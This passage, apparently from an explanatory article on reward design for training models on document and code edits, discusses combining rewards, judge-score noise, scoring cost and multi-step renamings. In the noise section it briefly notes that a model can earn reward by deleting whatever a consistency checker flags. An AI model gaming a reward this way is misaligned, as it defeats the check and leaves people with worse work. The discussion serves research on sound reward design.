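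Adding more rewards can make a model worse. Ouyang and colleagues found that rewards for correct formatting or for similarity to a reference solution often left models worse than no reward training. Combining several rewards from the start often made performance collapse in diffusion models, which refine a whole text in repeated passes instead of writing it word by word. Introducing the rewards in stages largely prevented this. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends keeping the results of running the code as the main reward and adding intermediate rewards when that reward is too rare to learn from.

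These experiments support checking both the edit and the resulting document. But none of them compared a local reward with a before-and-after reward on the same editing tasks and counted the broken links.

### Noise, cost and unfinished changes

The before-and-after reward misses whatever $\Phi$ doesn't measure. If $\Phi$ counts only broken references, edit A earns zero, and adding a local reward for good drafting would bring it to +1. If $\Phi$ comes from a consistency checker, the model can still earn reward by deleting whatever the checker flags. Judges can also miss small changes. Zhao and colleagues found that general-purpose models often overlooked them and gave edited images inflated scores. Training with those models as judges raised the overall score by 0.11 to 0.15 points, compared with 0.30 for a judge trained for the purpose.

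The difference between two uncertain scores is less certain than either score alone. If a judge's score for the same contract varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two independent scores varies with a standard deviation of $3\sqrt{2}$, or about 4.2 points. The wrong pointer in clause 9.2 changed the average clause score by only half a point. Test results usually don't have this problem, because the same code normally gives the same result.

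A judge can avoid the subtraction by comparing the two versions directly. To create training data for their judge, Zhao and colleagues had a model list the differences between two images, then had a model use that list to score the edit. The resulting 8-billion-parameter judge was off by an average of 0.62 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.81 for an open model almost 30 times its size. For contracts, a list of differences could help a judge notice that a definition had changed, but it wouldn't include a pointer that should have changed and didn't.

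Frequent scoring also takes a lot of computation. If training uses eight sessions of 50 edits each, scoring after every edit takes 400 evaluations, compared with eight for scoring only the finished contracts. Ouyang and colleagues found that running even short programs slowed training for ordinary language models. For a large project, developers might run only the relevant tests after each patch and the full set at the end.

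Some good changes also make a document worse before they make it better. Renaming a function that 12 files use breaks the program until the model has updated the last file. The first edit might lose 40 points and the last might regain them. The total is fair, but a model that learns only from each edit's immediate reward would learn not to start the renaming. It can help to delay scoring until later edits are made, or to compare the result with and without each edit. The simplest solution is to treat the whole renaming as one edit and score the finished code, although this makes it harder to tell which of the 12 changes was wrong if a test fails. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* advises giving rewards at the finest level where the feedback is still trustworthy, and for a renaming, that level is the complete set of changes.
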